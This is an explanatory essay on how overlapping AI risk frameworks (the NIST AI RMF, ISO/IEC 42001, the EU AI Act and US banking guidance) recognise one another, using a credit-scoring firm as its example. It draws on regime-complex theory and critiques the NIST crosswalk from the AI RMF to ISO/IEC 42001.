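# Overlapping AI risk frameworks and mutual recognition

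## What AI risk frameworks are and how one can recognise another

An AI risk framework is a set of rules or recommendations for finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system may do. Some are laws, some are standards that a firm can buy and follow, and some are free guidance from a government agency. Different bodies wrote them at different times, so a firm that builds or uses AI usually faces several at once. They require much of the same work, such as recording what the system is for, testing it, keeping records and putting someone in charge. Recognition means that whoever applies one framework accepts work done under another. This can spare a firm from repeating the same test for each framework, but a test can also be missed if each side assumes that the other required it.

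Take a firm that sells a credit-scoring system to banks in the EU and the United States. The system turns an applicant's income and payment history into a number, and the bank uses the number to decide on a loan. Quite a few people want something from this firm:

- A US bank's purchasing department wants an account of how the firm's practice compares with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
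- The same bank's model-risk staff want test results and monitoring data, because their supervisor expects the bank to validate the models it relies on.
- Large customers on both sides of the Atlantic want a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.
- EU authorities will want, from 2 December 2027, proof that this particular system meets the EU's AI Act.
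- An EU applicant whom the bank turns down may want an explanation of the decision, and the bank will need the firm's help to give one.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that do not know which frameworks to comply with or which assessors to hire to check their compliance.

### The three general frameworks and the sector rules

NIST (2023) describes the NIST AI RMF as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use. It has four functions. "Govern" covers the whole organisation, including its policies, roles and risk tolerance. The other three can apply to a single system. "Map" means setting out the context, which for the credit-scoring firm includes who will use the score, on whom, and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing, for instance, whether the score predicts default equally well for different groups of borrowers. "Manage"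 means acting on the results and continuing to monitor the system. No one issues certificates for following the framework, so a firm that reports its alignment is relying on its own assessment. NIST is now revising the first version.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, meaning that it sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not for its products. The organisation must set policies, assess risks and effects on people, and correct any problems it finds. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives and notes that a certificate typically runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) states on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does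 not certify products or services".

The EU AI Act is binding law that applies to individual AI systems. It sorts them into four levels of risk, from prohibited to minimal, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems. The Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a credit-scoring system is classified by its intended purpose, without calculating that combination. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, while a bank that uses the system is the deployer. Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud.

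Examples from the European Commission show that a system's classification depends heavily on its purpose. A system that scores a person to support a mortgage decision is high-risk, but one that a bank uses solely to monitor its credit exposure after granting the loan is not, even though the two could run on much the same data and code. The provider of a high-risk system has to deliver risk management, sound training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. A careful measurement under the NIST AI RMF might show that a given credit score does little harm in practice, but it would still be high-risk under the law. Dhiman advises keeping both assessments on file and not averaging them.

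These duties do not yet apply to the credit-scoring firm. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that this was partly because the technical standards were late.

Sector regulation is older and narrower. In US banking, the main text on models is the Federal Reserve's nonbinding guidance SR 26-2 of 17 April 2026, which replaced the long-standing SR 11-7 and describes how banks should validate and monitor their models. It does not change the status of the NIST AI RMF, which no financial regulator has adopted as a rule, according to the *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), an industry manual from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts. Supervisors direct their expectations at the bank, which usually passes them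 on to its supplier by contract.

### Conformity assessment and accreditation

Conformity assessment is any testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets a requirement. Its independence varies widely, because a firm may check itself or hire an outside assessor. If the firm hires an assessor, the buyer has to trust the assessor as well. Accreditation supports that trust by having an official body confirm that the assessor is competent.

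In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) assesses the bodies that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body sends auditors to compare the credit-scoring firm's processes with the standard, and issues a certificate if they meet it. ANAB judges only the certification body, which in turn judges only the firm's management system. ISO (2025) has published a separate standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, which accreditation bodies can use in their assessments. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a year and a half before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so anyone relying on an early certificate may want to check which requirements its issuer had to meet.

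EU product law has a parallel chain, in which a national authority assesses and designates an assessor. The assessor then becomes a notified body and may check products under EU law. When a system conforms, the provider puts the CE marking on it. Under the Act's wording before the 2026 amendments, given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own product, without an outside assessor, through a procedure called internal control. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their providers can choose to check themselves if they have applied the official standards in full. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses, taking into account how well self-checking works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

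### Forms of recognition, from the weakest to the strongest

A crosswalk is a document that lists which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another. The credit-scoring firm can use one to see that the risk assessment it wrote for ISO/IEC 42001 is a decent start on the "map" function of the NIST AI RMF. A crosswalk has no legal force, so any customer or authority may disregard the correspondence. NIST hosts a list of crosswalks, most of them from outside contributors, but its *Crosswalk Documents* page warns that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either framework fully covers the other. If the correspondence is wrong, the firm is still responsible for any work it left undone.

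A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a firm from liability if it followed a named framework. In one common form, the affirmative defence, a firm that is sued or charged must prove that it followed the framework. Colorado's original AI Act offered such a defence and named both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, until the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. The defence depends on what the firm did, so a court may refuse it if the firm had a good written policy but ignored it. If a lender did everything the framework recommends and its credit score still treated borrowers unfairly, that law protects the lender, and the borrowers bear the loss unless another law applies.

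The EU has its own mechanism, called presumption of conformity. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have since 1985 set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that an authority that thinks the product falls short has to prove it.

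artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on quality management gives the credit-scoring firm no presumption about the accuracy of a score. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was published in October 2026, but it creates a presumption only once the Official Journal cites it. An authority can overturn the presumption by proving the product deficient. The provider is then liable and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

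Under deemed compliance, meeting one law counts as meeting a stated part of another. Unlike a presumption, this cannot be rebutted. A supervisor can still question whether the firm met the first law, but it cannot demand the same work again under the second. The amended AI Act has a similar provision. Its new Article 2(13) allows the EU to limit some of the Act's duties where a listed product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission has to specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The provision concerns AI in regulated products, so it does not cover credit scoring.

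Deemed compliance starts to change who is responsible. The firm answers under the first law, but the legislator is the one who judges that the two duties match. If that judgement is wrong, a risk can go untreated without anyone having broken a rule.

Mutual recognition of assessments is an agreement between governments to accept tests or certificates issued on each other's side, provided that the assessor applied the importing side's rules. An American laboratory could then check a product against EU law, and EU authorities would accept the result. Article 39 of the AI Act allows for this. Neither side changes its rules. An importing authority can typically still act against an unsafe product or challenge an assessor it no longer trusts, within the terms of the agreement. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product, and the assessor answers to the authority that designated it. Such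 an agreement would help the credit-scoring firm little on the EU side, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for its product.

Mutual recognition of rules goes furthest, because it allows a product that is lawful on one side to be sold on the other without meeting the second side's rules. EU member states do this with one another for many goods that have no common EU rules. An importing state can refuse a product only on grounds that the arrangement reserves, such as a threat to health. The exporting side's regulators have day-to-day responsibility, but the people harmed by a lax rule may live on the importing side. The AI Act instead applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

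### What the firm's certificate leaves open

Suppose that the credit-scoring firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a bank in Spain wants to know whether the score is safe to use on its applicants. The firm's written procedure requires a bias test before any model is released. The firm used data on German borrowers both to train the current model and to test it for bias. The auditors found the procedure, the test and a signature, and concluded that the management system works. They may well be right, but the Spanish bank still does not know whether the score misjudges people with seasonal income, who were rare in the German data. A sharp auditor might have raised this, but verifying the management system does not require retesting every model for every market.

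The AI Act treats the two questions separately. Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act. The provider must separately examine the technical documentation to check whether the AI system itself meets the requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is relevant at most to the quality management step, and the Commission does not consider the standard a match even for that. The question of the seasonal workers falls under the examination of the system.

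Dhiman describes treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the statute as "a category error with liability consequences". This follows from the legal texts. Dhiman also argues that one set of documents (the model's documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs, and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights) can serve the certifier, the firm's own risk staff and the EU authority. This seems plausible, since all three would use the same raw material, but Dhiman has not yet tried it in real organisations.

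The problem gets worse over time, because the certificate typically runs for three years and the firm may retrain its model in month four. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose requires a new conformity assessment. The certificate can stay valid even then, because the organisation's processes have not changed.

In Europe, the Act requires no notified body for the credit-scoring firm's product, so the ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may be the only outside auditor before the system goes on sale, and it audits the organisation rather than the score. Whether anyone independent examines the score then depends on the customer. A bank with a strong validation team will test the model on its own borrowers, but a small lender may rely on the certificate alone.

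## What theories of overlapping institutions predict

ISO, the EU and the US banking supervisors each wrote rules for their own reasons, and nobody planned the resulting division of work, which leaves the Spanish bank unsure about its seasonal workers. Political scientists have studied such arrangements for about two decades, mostly among treaties and international organisations. They disagree about whether overlap does more harm than good, but have described fairly precisely how it could do either.

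### Five sets of rules for plant genes

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the idea of a regime complex. A regime here means the rules and procedures that states have agreed on for some subject. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed hierarchy, so a decision in one forum does not automatically bind the others.

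Raustiala and Victor's example is the ownership of plant genes. For most of history, anyone with a seed was free to breed from it. Genetic engineering changed this from the 1970s, because the firms that modified plants and the countries where the wild plants grew both expected to earn a lot from them. No single negotiation settled who owned what. Raustiala and Victor find the rules spread over five institutions: a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of international gene banks, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

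The WTO and the biodiversity convention have roughly the same member states, yet their rules partly undercut each other. Governments' trade ministers agreed at the WTO to require patents or a similar right for new plant varieties, while their environment ministers agreed at the biodiversity talks that countries supplying wild plants should get a share of the profits.

Raustiala and Victor make four predictions about any regime complex. Negotiators have to work around rules that already exist elsewhere. Each government takes its demands to the forum where it expects to do best. Contradictions build up between institutions, because members can fix those within a single institution fairly quickly. Finally, negotiators write broad rules because they can't foresee every conflict, and they leave the people who apply the rules to find out what works.

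Gene banks had always given samples to anyone who asked, but the biodiversity convention gave each state control over access to its plants. At first the banks tried to ignore the convention, or to keep samples from before 1992 apart from later ones. Separation proved expensive and nearly unworkable, because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains. In 2002, after about ten years, governments agreed on an FAO treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Anyone who sells a product bred from the pool pays a share of the profits into a fund. Comparing the two sets of rules in 1992 would have revealed the conflict, but little about the practical difficulties, which the banks learned through experience.

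### How overlap can do harm

In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, which introduces studies from six fields, Alter and Meunier (2009) define forum shopping as picking the venue most likely to give a favourable decision on a particular problem. Their clearest example comes from Judith Kelley's work on election monitoring. Governments invited monitors they expected to be friendly and made it difficult for others to work. The monitors competed for attention, so they gathered in capital cities, where the journalists were, and neglected the countryside. When their reports disagreed, a government could use the disagreement to defend a suspect election. A firm that picks and pays its own AI auditor has a similar opportunity to choose a friendly one.

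Strategic inconsistency means writing a rule in one forum to undermine a rule in another. In 1983 developing countries used the FAO, where they were dominant, to declare all plant genes a common heritage, including those in commercially bred varieties. The declaration was not binding, and eight industrialised countries registered reservations. In 1989 the FAO added an "agreed interpretation" loose enough for most of the eight to join, although the two sides still disagreed about who owned the bred varieties. In 1991 the developing countries wanted to own their wild plants, and the FAO dropped the common heritage principle.

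Drezner (2009), in *The power and peril of international regime complexity*, argues that complexity tends to favour powerful states because they can pay for the lawyers and experts needed to navigate so many rules. Weaker states have sometimes benefited too. When developing countries lost ground on drug patents in the WTO, they turned to the World Health Organization (WHO) and other bodies for statements about public health, then used these to win more flexibility in the WTO's own rules.

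Overlap can even produce gaps. Alter and Meunier cite Charli Carpenter's research on campaign groups, which found that important causes can fail to get attention because they span the work of so many organisations that no single group can make them its own.

How often this happens is less clear. Christina Davis, who wrote the trade study in the collection, suspects that real opportunities for forum shopping are rarer than scholars think. Alter and Meunier also do not expect complexity to matter much where governments agree on the problem and the solution, because those governments will resolve contradictions quickly. On that view, two AI frameworks that both include a bias test should cause little trouble beyond paperwork, unless their authors disagree about the test's purpose.

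### How overlap can help

Keohane and Victor (2011) argue for flexibility in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. Governments differ widely in their willingness and ability to cut emissions, so a single comprehensive regime has little chance. Narrower institutions can address parts of the problem without waiting for every government. In a 2010 lecture, Keohane conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, and recommended making "the best of a bad situation".

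According to a Harvard Belfer Center summary of the argument, dispersed institutions are not automatically flexible, because they can also multiply vetoes and end in gridlock. Keohane and Victor set six criteria for a good regime complex, including coherence and accountability, and found that their main example, the climate arrangements of the time, did not meet them. Their defence of regime complexes, which is the best known, therefore rests on a comparison with the realistic alternatives.

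Overlapping institutions may also become orderly on their own. Gehring and Faude argued in 2014 that institutions and their member states adapt to overlap by dividing up the work, which spares them conflicts over jurisdiction. In the trade in genetically modified crops, they found that the WTO, the FAO and the WHO had each taken on different tasks. *Order out of Chaos* (2020) reports something similar for carbon management, where private organisations have written many rules. These rules are more orderly than their number would suggest because they are based on public ones.

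Rival institutions can also reach places that a single institution could not. Kelley found that competition among election monitors brought in more money and offered a way round deadlock in any one organisation. She suggests that fewer governments might have let monitors in if the UN had become the main monitor.

### Hierarchy and differentiation

Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt argue that the results of overlap depend on the hierarchy and differentiation among institutions in a regime complex. Hierarchy is the extent to which some institutions accept another's right to set the rules. Differentiation is the extent to which the institutions do different jobs. Unlike Raustiala and Victor, Henning and Pratt count hierarchical sets of institutions as regime complexes.

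Hierarchy and differentiation should both reduce forum shopping. With a hierarchy, someone can settle conflicts between rules, so governments have fewer conflicting rules to choose from. With differentiation, a dissatisfied government can't get the same service from another institution. Classifying overlapping institutions by these two features gives four types.

| Structure | What Henning and Pratt expect | Example |
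|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, different jobs | Consistent rules, little forum shopping, strong compliance | Financial regulation, where more than 20 standard-setters work under the Financial Stability Board |
| Hierarchy, same jobs | Some conflict between rules, which the top institution limits | Peacekeeping, with the UN above 13 regional organisations |
| No hierarchy, different jobs | Little forum shopping, middling compliance, nobody to settle conflicts | Climate change |
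| No hierarchy, same jobs | The most forum shopping and the weakest compliance | Biodiversity, including the rules on plant genes |

Five companion studies tested these expectations on eight regime complexes and mostly confirmed them. Nuclear arms control is a particularly useful case because its structure changed over time. Early on, having a core treaty surrounded by specialised agreements coincided with consistent rules and strong compliance, and compliance weakened as both structural features eroded. Carbon-offset certification is probably the closest analogue to AI certification. Several certifiers do much the same job with no authority overseeing them, and Pratt found that they had very little effect on behaviour.

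Pratt's results for election monitoring are more favourable than Kelley's. Pratt found that differences in the monitors' region and strictness limited forum shopping. One possible reason is that inviting a notoriously lax monitor suggests that a government has something to hide. If so, companies would find it harder to shop for AI certificates when buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, which few can at present.

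In the euro crisis, the lenders overlapped without a hierarchy, yet the borrowing countries changed their policies more than the theory predicts. Henning attributes this to governments making the lenders work together. Deliberate cooperation can apparently substitute in part for a hierarchy.

The whole scheme warrants caution. The same group of scholars developed and tested it, and Henning and Pratt themselves ask for better measures of both features. They also mostly measure whether governments changed their behaviour to fit the rules, but an AI firm could comply fully with a rule that does nothing for safety. Both features have drawbacks. A hierarchy adapts slowly when its members disagree, and an institution without competitors can drift away from what its members want.

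### One institution for AI, or many

*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes international AI governance as a variety of new and partly overlapping arrangements. An earlier study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg covered more than a hundred institutions and, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of functions. These findings place AI in the bottom row of the table, where Henning and Pratt expect the most forum shopping. Henning and Pratt also expect such arrangements to be unstable, since competition should eventually produce either a winner or a division of labour.

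The prediction should hold best where no common authority exists. Inside the EU, a court or the legislature can settle a conflict between the AI Act and a voluntary standard. Alter and Meunier regard the lack of such a hierarchy as the distinguishing feature of international overlap. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the theory works reasonably well for commercial AI rules, such as the NIST AI RMF and the AI Act, but not for the governance of artificial general intelligence as a whole.

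*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of treaties to assess whether a single international institution would do better. A strong central body can prevent contradictory policies, such as those on ozone and climate. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but from 1987 it encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and this took decades to correct. Having many forums is also expensive for small states and civil society groups, which have to send people to all of them.

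However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. A central body also lets lobbyists focus on one institution, and if its rules are strict, the leading AI powers may not join. Cihon and colleagues conclude that much depends on the body's design, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing institutions organise themselves.

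The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favors having many institutions. They can work on several problems at once, include different members for each, and begin work before any country has ratified a treaty. The paper acknowledges that this can lead to gaps, redundancy and forum shopping. To address the gaps and redundancy, it recommends that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset.

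Floridi (2026) argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that shared principles have begun to hinder AI governance. Governments keep issuing urgent declarations on AI, but nothing happens to anyone who ignores them, so each new declaration counts for less. Companies learn to take part in the drafting while changing little. The public assumes someone is in charge, which reduces pressure for binding law.

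Floridi objects to non-binding rules that take the place of law, but not to those that prepare the way for it, as decades of data protection guidelines did for the EU's data protection regulation. Floridi distinguishes the two by checking whether a text has a review or expiry date, commits its signatories to a binding successor by a certain time, assigns duties to identifiable actors, and requires monitoring or reporting. The declarations of the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits fail these tests, as does UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD's AI principles arguably pass, because the organisation already had a system of peer review.

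One could object that all regimes start out this way. For example, nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but the non-proliferation treaty dates from 1968. Floridi replies that AI develops faster and that the most powerful actors benefit from keeping its governance fragmented. This is plausible, but Floridi has not measured any loss of credibility. The evidence comes from research on false alarms and from some 15 years of self-regulation in the digital industry, which ended with binding EU laws. That ending may suggest that ignored principles eventually lead to law, at least where a legislator can pass one. Floridi doubts that this would work internationally, where no such legislator exists.

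Those who favour many institutions often appeal to Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, as Faveri and colleagues do. Ostrom found governments, private actors and civil society managing shared resources without central control. Floridi gives the centralising side's strongest answer, which is that such arrangements succeed when participants have compatible goals, monitor one another and punish breaches with graduated penalties, and that AI governance has little of this. The other side's best reply is that a central body would need the consent of the states and companies with the most to lose from it. China's 2025 proposal for a new AI organisation, open to any state without a test of shared values, suggests that governments are still adding institutions. Guey and colleagues interpret the proposal as an attempt to contest the existing institutions from outside.

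The two sides are closer than they seem, because both positions depend on how well the links between frameworks work. Floridi would accept separate national regimes if they had real penalties and were linked by mutual recognition and coordinated enforcement. Carnegie wants its many institutions to complement one another. The AI cases can provide some evidence on how well such links work.

### What would count as evidence

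Cihon and colleagues propose monitoring whether AI institutions contradict one another, take steps to complement one another, and fill gaps on their own initiative. They suggest expert surveys, maps of who cites whom, and software that compares texts. These methods would reveal a good deal about institutions but little about whether anyone tested a credit score properly. Finding that out requires comparing what happened to individual tasks, such as a bias test or an incident report, before and after one framework recognised another.

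| Outcome | What the evidence has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | No framework in the set requires a particular safety task, or each leaves it to another | A firm skipped a task that one framework does require |
| Forum shopping | Someone had two or more usable options and chose one because they expected a more favourable result | They chose the option that was nearer or more familiar |
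| Upward convergence | Rules or practices became more alike, and the weaker side now does safety work that it did not do before | The weaker side adopted the stricter side's vocabulary |
| Downward convergence | Rules or practices became more alike because the stricter side gave up useful safety work | The stricter side dropped a test that only repeated another |
| Convergence on paper only | The texts became more alike, but testing, audits and enforcement stayed the same | The new rules have not yet had time to change anything |
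| Mere duplication | Someone did the same work twice and learned nothing from the second round | A second assessor caught what the first had missed |

Forum shopping is hard to prove because it depends on a firm's motive. A firm that picks the cheapest certifier may simply want to save money, or the certifier may be cheap because its reviews are less thorough. A statement from the firm about its reasons would help, as would a pattern such as customers leaving a certifier soon after it became stricter.

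Requirements that look like duplicates can involve different work. If the credit-scoring firm runs its bias test twice on the same German borrowers, once for the certifier and once for the EU file, the second run is wasted. But a test on Spanish borrowers would be new work, even if both frameworks list it under the same heading. As frameworks converge, they can require more documentation but less testing, so it is safer to judge each task separately than to call a whole framework stricter or weaker.

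Two frameworks may grow alike because both responded to the same scandal rather than because they overlap. Alter and Meunier asked their contributors what would probably have happened without the overlapping institutions. The same question is useful for AI risk frameworks, although the answer will often be a guess.

Three questions apply to every case:

- What does one side accept from the other? It could be a written comparison, a test result, a certificate or compliance with a whole law.
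- Who checks it, and who chose the checker?
- Which safety work does the arrangement add, drop or repeat?

The theories suggest that where one side accepts only a description of the other's procedures, the frameworks will most likely converge only on paper, since nobody has to change a test to match two headings. Where a firm can choose its assessor, much depends on who oversees the assessors. An accreditation body that removes lax certifiers provides some of the hierarchy that Henning and Pratt consider important, which should make forum shopping rarer. Where a legislator declares two duties equivalent, firms have little to choose between, but any gap will affect every firm under that law.

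Work that firms have dropped will be the hardest to find, since they keep records of the tests they ran but seldom of those they stopped running because another framework seemed to cover them.

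## The NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

The credit-scoring firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its American customer wants to know how the firm's practice compares with the NIST AI RMF. NIST's website lists a crosswalk from the framework to the standard, which seems to address this question, and names Microsoft as the provider. The crosswalk's title refers to "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001" (final draft international standard), so Microsoft worked from the last draft before publication. ISO normally allows only editorial changes after that stage, so the draft probably differs little from the standard that auditors now use.

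NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk describes the AI RMF accurately, contains no advertising, and maps to a resource anyone can use free of charge. They don't promise to check whether the items it pairs correspond, so a listing doesn't establish that the mapping is sound. It is also hard to see how ISO/IEC 42001 meets the free-of-charge condition, since ISO sells the standard and a customer has to buy a copy to verify Microsoft's crosswalk.

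### What the document contains

The crosswalk that NIST hosts has two columns. The left lists all 72 subcategories of the NIST AI RMF, which are the specific outcomes under its four functions. For each one, the right gives the numbers and titles of one to nine entries from the ISO standard. Many of the numbers start with a B because they refer to the guidance in Annex B. Annex A contains the controls themselves, with matching numbers.

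Microsoft gives no reason for any link and does not say how strong it is. The crosswalk also contains minor mistakes that a second reader would probably have caught. B.3.2 refers to "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another, and the subcategory Govern 5.2 appears twice with different ISO entries.

Every subcategory has an ISO entry, so the crosswalk has no blanks. Blanks are arguably the most useful part of a crosswalk, because they show a firm what it still has to do. NIST also hosts a 2025 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, by INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology. In that document, 8 of the framework's 19 categories have no counterpart, including everything under "manage". More blanks are to be expected because ISO/IEC 42005 is a much narrower standard, but they still show a firm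 that assessing an impact does not reduce it.

INCITS also took more care to identify ISO provisions that NIST lacks. Its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO guidance on AI risk, is available on NIST's site and lists a clause on communication and consultation that has no match in the AI RMF. Microsoft's crosswalk maps only from NIST to ISO, so it omits ISO requirements that NIST lacks.

### What gets lost between the columns

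Five of the 72 rows give a fair idea of the problem.

| NIST subcategory | What it calls for | ISO entries beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems, resourced according to risk priorities | Resource documentation; data, tooling, computing and human resources |
| Govern 1.7 | Procedures for phasing out AI systems safely | Operation and monitoring |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation; a demonstration that the system is safe and can fail safely | Verification and validation; operation and monitoring; event logs; risk assessment |
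| Measure 2.7 | An evaluation of security and resilience | Seven entries, including roles, other policies, development data and design documentation |
| Measure 2.11 | An evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results | Impact on individuals and groups; impact on society |

An inventory is a list of every AI system an organisation has. NIST explains, in text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Govern 1.6*, that such a list lets a firm quickly find out when it last refreshed a model, or how many models it has in use and how many people they affect, and that a partial list may not have the same value. The ISO entries concern what an AI system depends on, such as its data, tools, computers and staff. Our firm could describe all of this thoroughly for its credit score and still not know that its marketing department uses a second model to decide whom to invite to apply. The match may be based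 on little more than similar wording, because NIST wants the inventory to be properly "resourced" and the ISO titles are about "resources".

An auditor would be unlikely to certify a firm that could not name its AI systems. The standard requires a firm to define the scope of its management system, which is difficult without some sort of list. But the firm may legitimately define that scope narrowly. For example, the certificate that Amazon's cloud business AWS obtained in November 2024 covered four named services. A complete list of what a certificate covers may therefore omit other AI systems the company runs.

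The row on phasing out systems lists only one ISO entry, which is about running them. Suppose the firm withdraws its credit score after five years. By then a bank may also be using the score to set overdraft limits, and someone has to find this out before the scores stop arriving or, worse, keep arriving from a model that nobody maintains. Monitoring might reveal who still uses the score, but it is not a procedure for switching it off. A related NIST subcategory, Manage 2.4, covers deactivating systems that do not work as intended. Microsoft matched it to four ISO entries, on intended use, user information, technical documentation and design processes, and none of their titles mentions deactivation.

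For testing, the closest ISO control is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a software vendor's paraphrase, says the firm must document its testing procedures and specify how and when to apply them. Measure 2.6 goes further, calling for the firm to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the firm's tolerance, and that the system fails safely when it operates "beyond its knowledge limits". An applicant with seasonal income is beyond the limits of a model trained on salaried Germans. The firm would have to show what the model does with such an applicant, for example that it refers the case to a human. A firm could have a well-documented test procedure that never included such a case.

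The difference is smaller than it appears because NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. A firm with a high tolerance could pass Measure 2.6 with a mediocre product, but it would still have to produce evidence about the product.

The bias row is stranger. Microsoft linked the evaluation of bias only to two entries on assessing impact, though one would expect a link to verification and validation or to the control on data quality. An impact assessment can consist of someone writing that the score might disadvantage seasonal workers and proposing to monitor it. The Spanish bank needs to know how often the score wrongly rejects these workers. A good impact assessor would measure this, but a firm that followed the crosswalk could reasonably believe that a written paragraph was enough.

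The security row lists seven ISO entries but, again, none for verification and validation, so the number of entries in a row is a poor guide to how much of the work they cover. The entry on other organisational policies may be there because many firms handle security under a separate standard.

### Why the links do not chain

Combining two mappings through ISO/IEC 42001 can overstate how far work done under the NIST AI RMF counts towards the EU AI Act. Microsoft's crosswalk maps the RMF's inventory of AI systems to resource documentation in ISO/IEC 42001. TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act*, from a vendor of compliance tools, maps resource documentation to Article 11 of the Act, on technical documentation. Together, they suggest that a list of a firm's models goes some way towards the technical file for its credit-scoring model. But the list shows little more than that the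 model exists, and an EU authority would expect the file to explain how the model works and how well it performs.

The underlying error is easy to see with a small example. Let each framework be the set of tasks it requires:

- Framework A requires {a, b}: list every AI system, and name the people responsible for each.
- Framework B requires {b, c}: name the people responsible, and record the training data.
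- Framework C requires {c, d}: record the training data, and test the accuracy of the system.

Overlap between frameworks is not transitive. Framework A shares requirement b with framework B, and B shares requirement c with framework C, but A and C have no requirements in common. A firm that has done everything in A has therefore not started on C.

Inclusion is transitive. If B contains every task in A, and C contains every task in B, then a firm that has completed C has also completed A. Equality is also transitive, and it holds in both directions. A reader could therefore safely join two mappings if they knew that each link was an inclusion in the right direction, but a plain crosswalk does not include this information.

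### NIST's stricter method

NIST has a better method, which it developed for cybersecurity and privacy documents. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) defines a crosswalk as a mapping that records only that two items are related, and ranks it as the least informative style of mapping. It says that such mappings "save people a little time" but that users still have to read both documents to understand the relationship.

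Under their method, the expert first writes down who the mapping is for, why they would use it, what kinds of items it compares, which direction it runs, and how complete it will be. The expert then chooses a style of mapping, tries it on a sample, and has other experts review that sample. The expert also records a reason for each link. One style uses five labels from set theory. The last column of the table below shows what each label would mean for a firm that has already done the second framework's task.

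| Label for task A against task B | Meaning | If the firm has done B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B are the same in substance | A is done |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | A is done |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Part of A remains |
| Intersects with | They share something, and each has something the other lacks | Part of A remains, and the firm has to find out which part |
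| No relationship | They share nothing | A has not begun |

Each label also needs a rationale, which may be the wording, the meaning, or the result of carrying out the two tasks. The choice of rationale can change the label. For example, NIST's cybersecurity framework refers to authorised "users" where its privacy framework has "individuals" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. The two sentences only intersect when judged by wording, but are equal when judged by meaning, provided that the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

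A reviewer comparing results would label the relationship between Govern 1.6 and the ISO controls on resources "intersects with" at best, because the NIST task produces a list of systems and the ISO controls produce a description of what each system needs. A stricter reviewer might choose "no relationship".

Another style describes how one task helps to achieve another, and would suit the safety row better. Verification and validation is "integral to" showing that a system is safe, because nobody can show safety without testing, though testing alone may not be enough. This style also has a label for items that contradict each other, whereas a crosswalk can only leave them out or link them, which would suggest that they agree.

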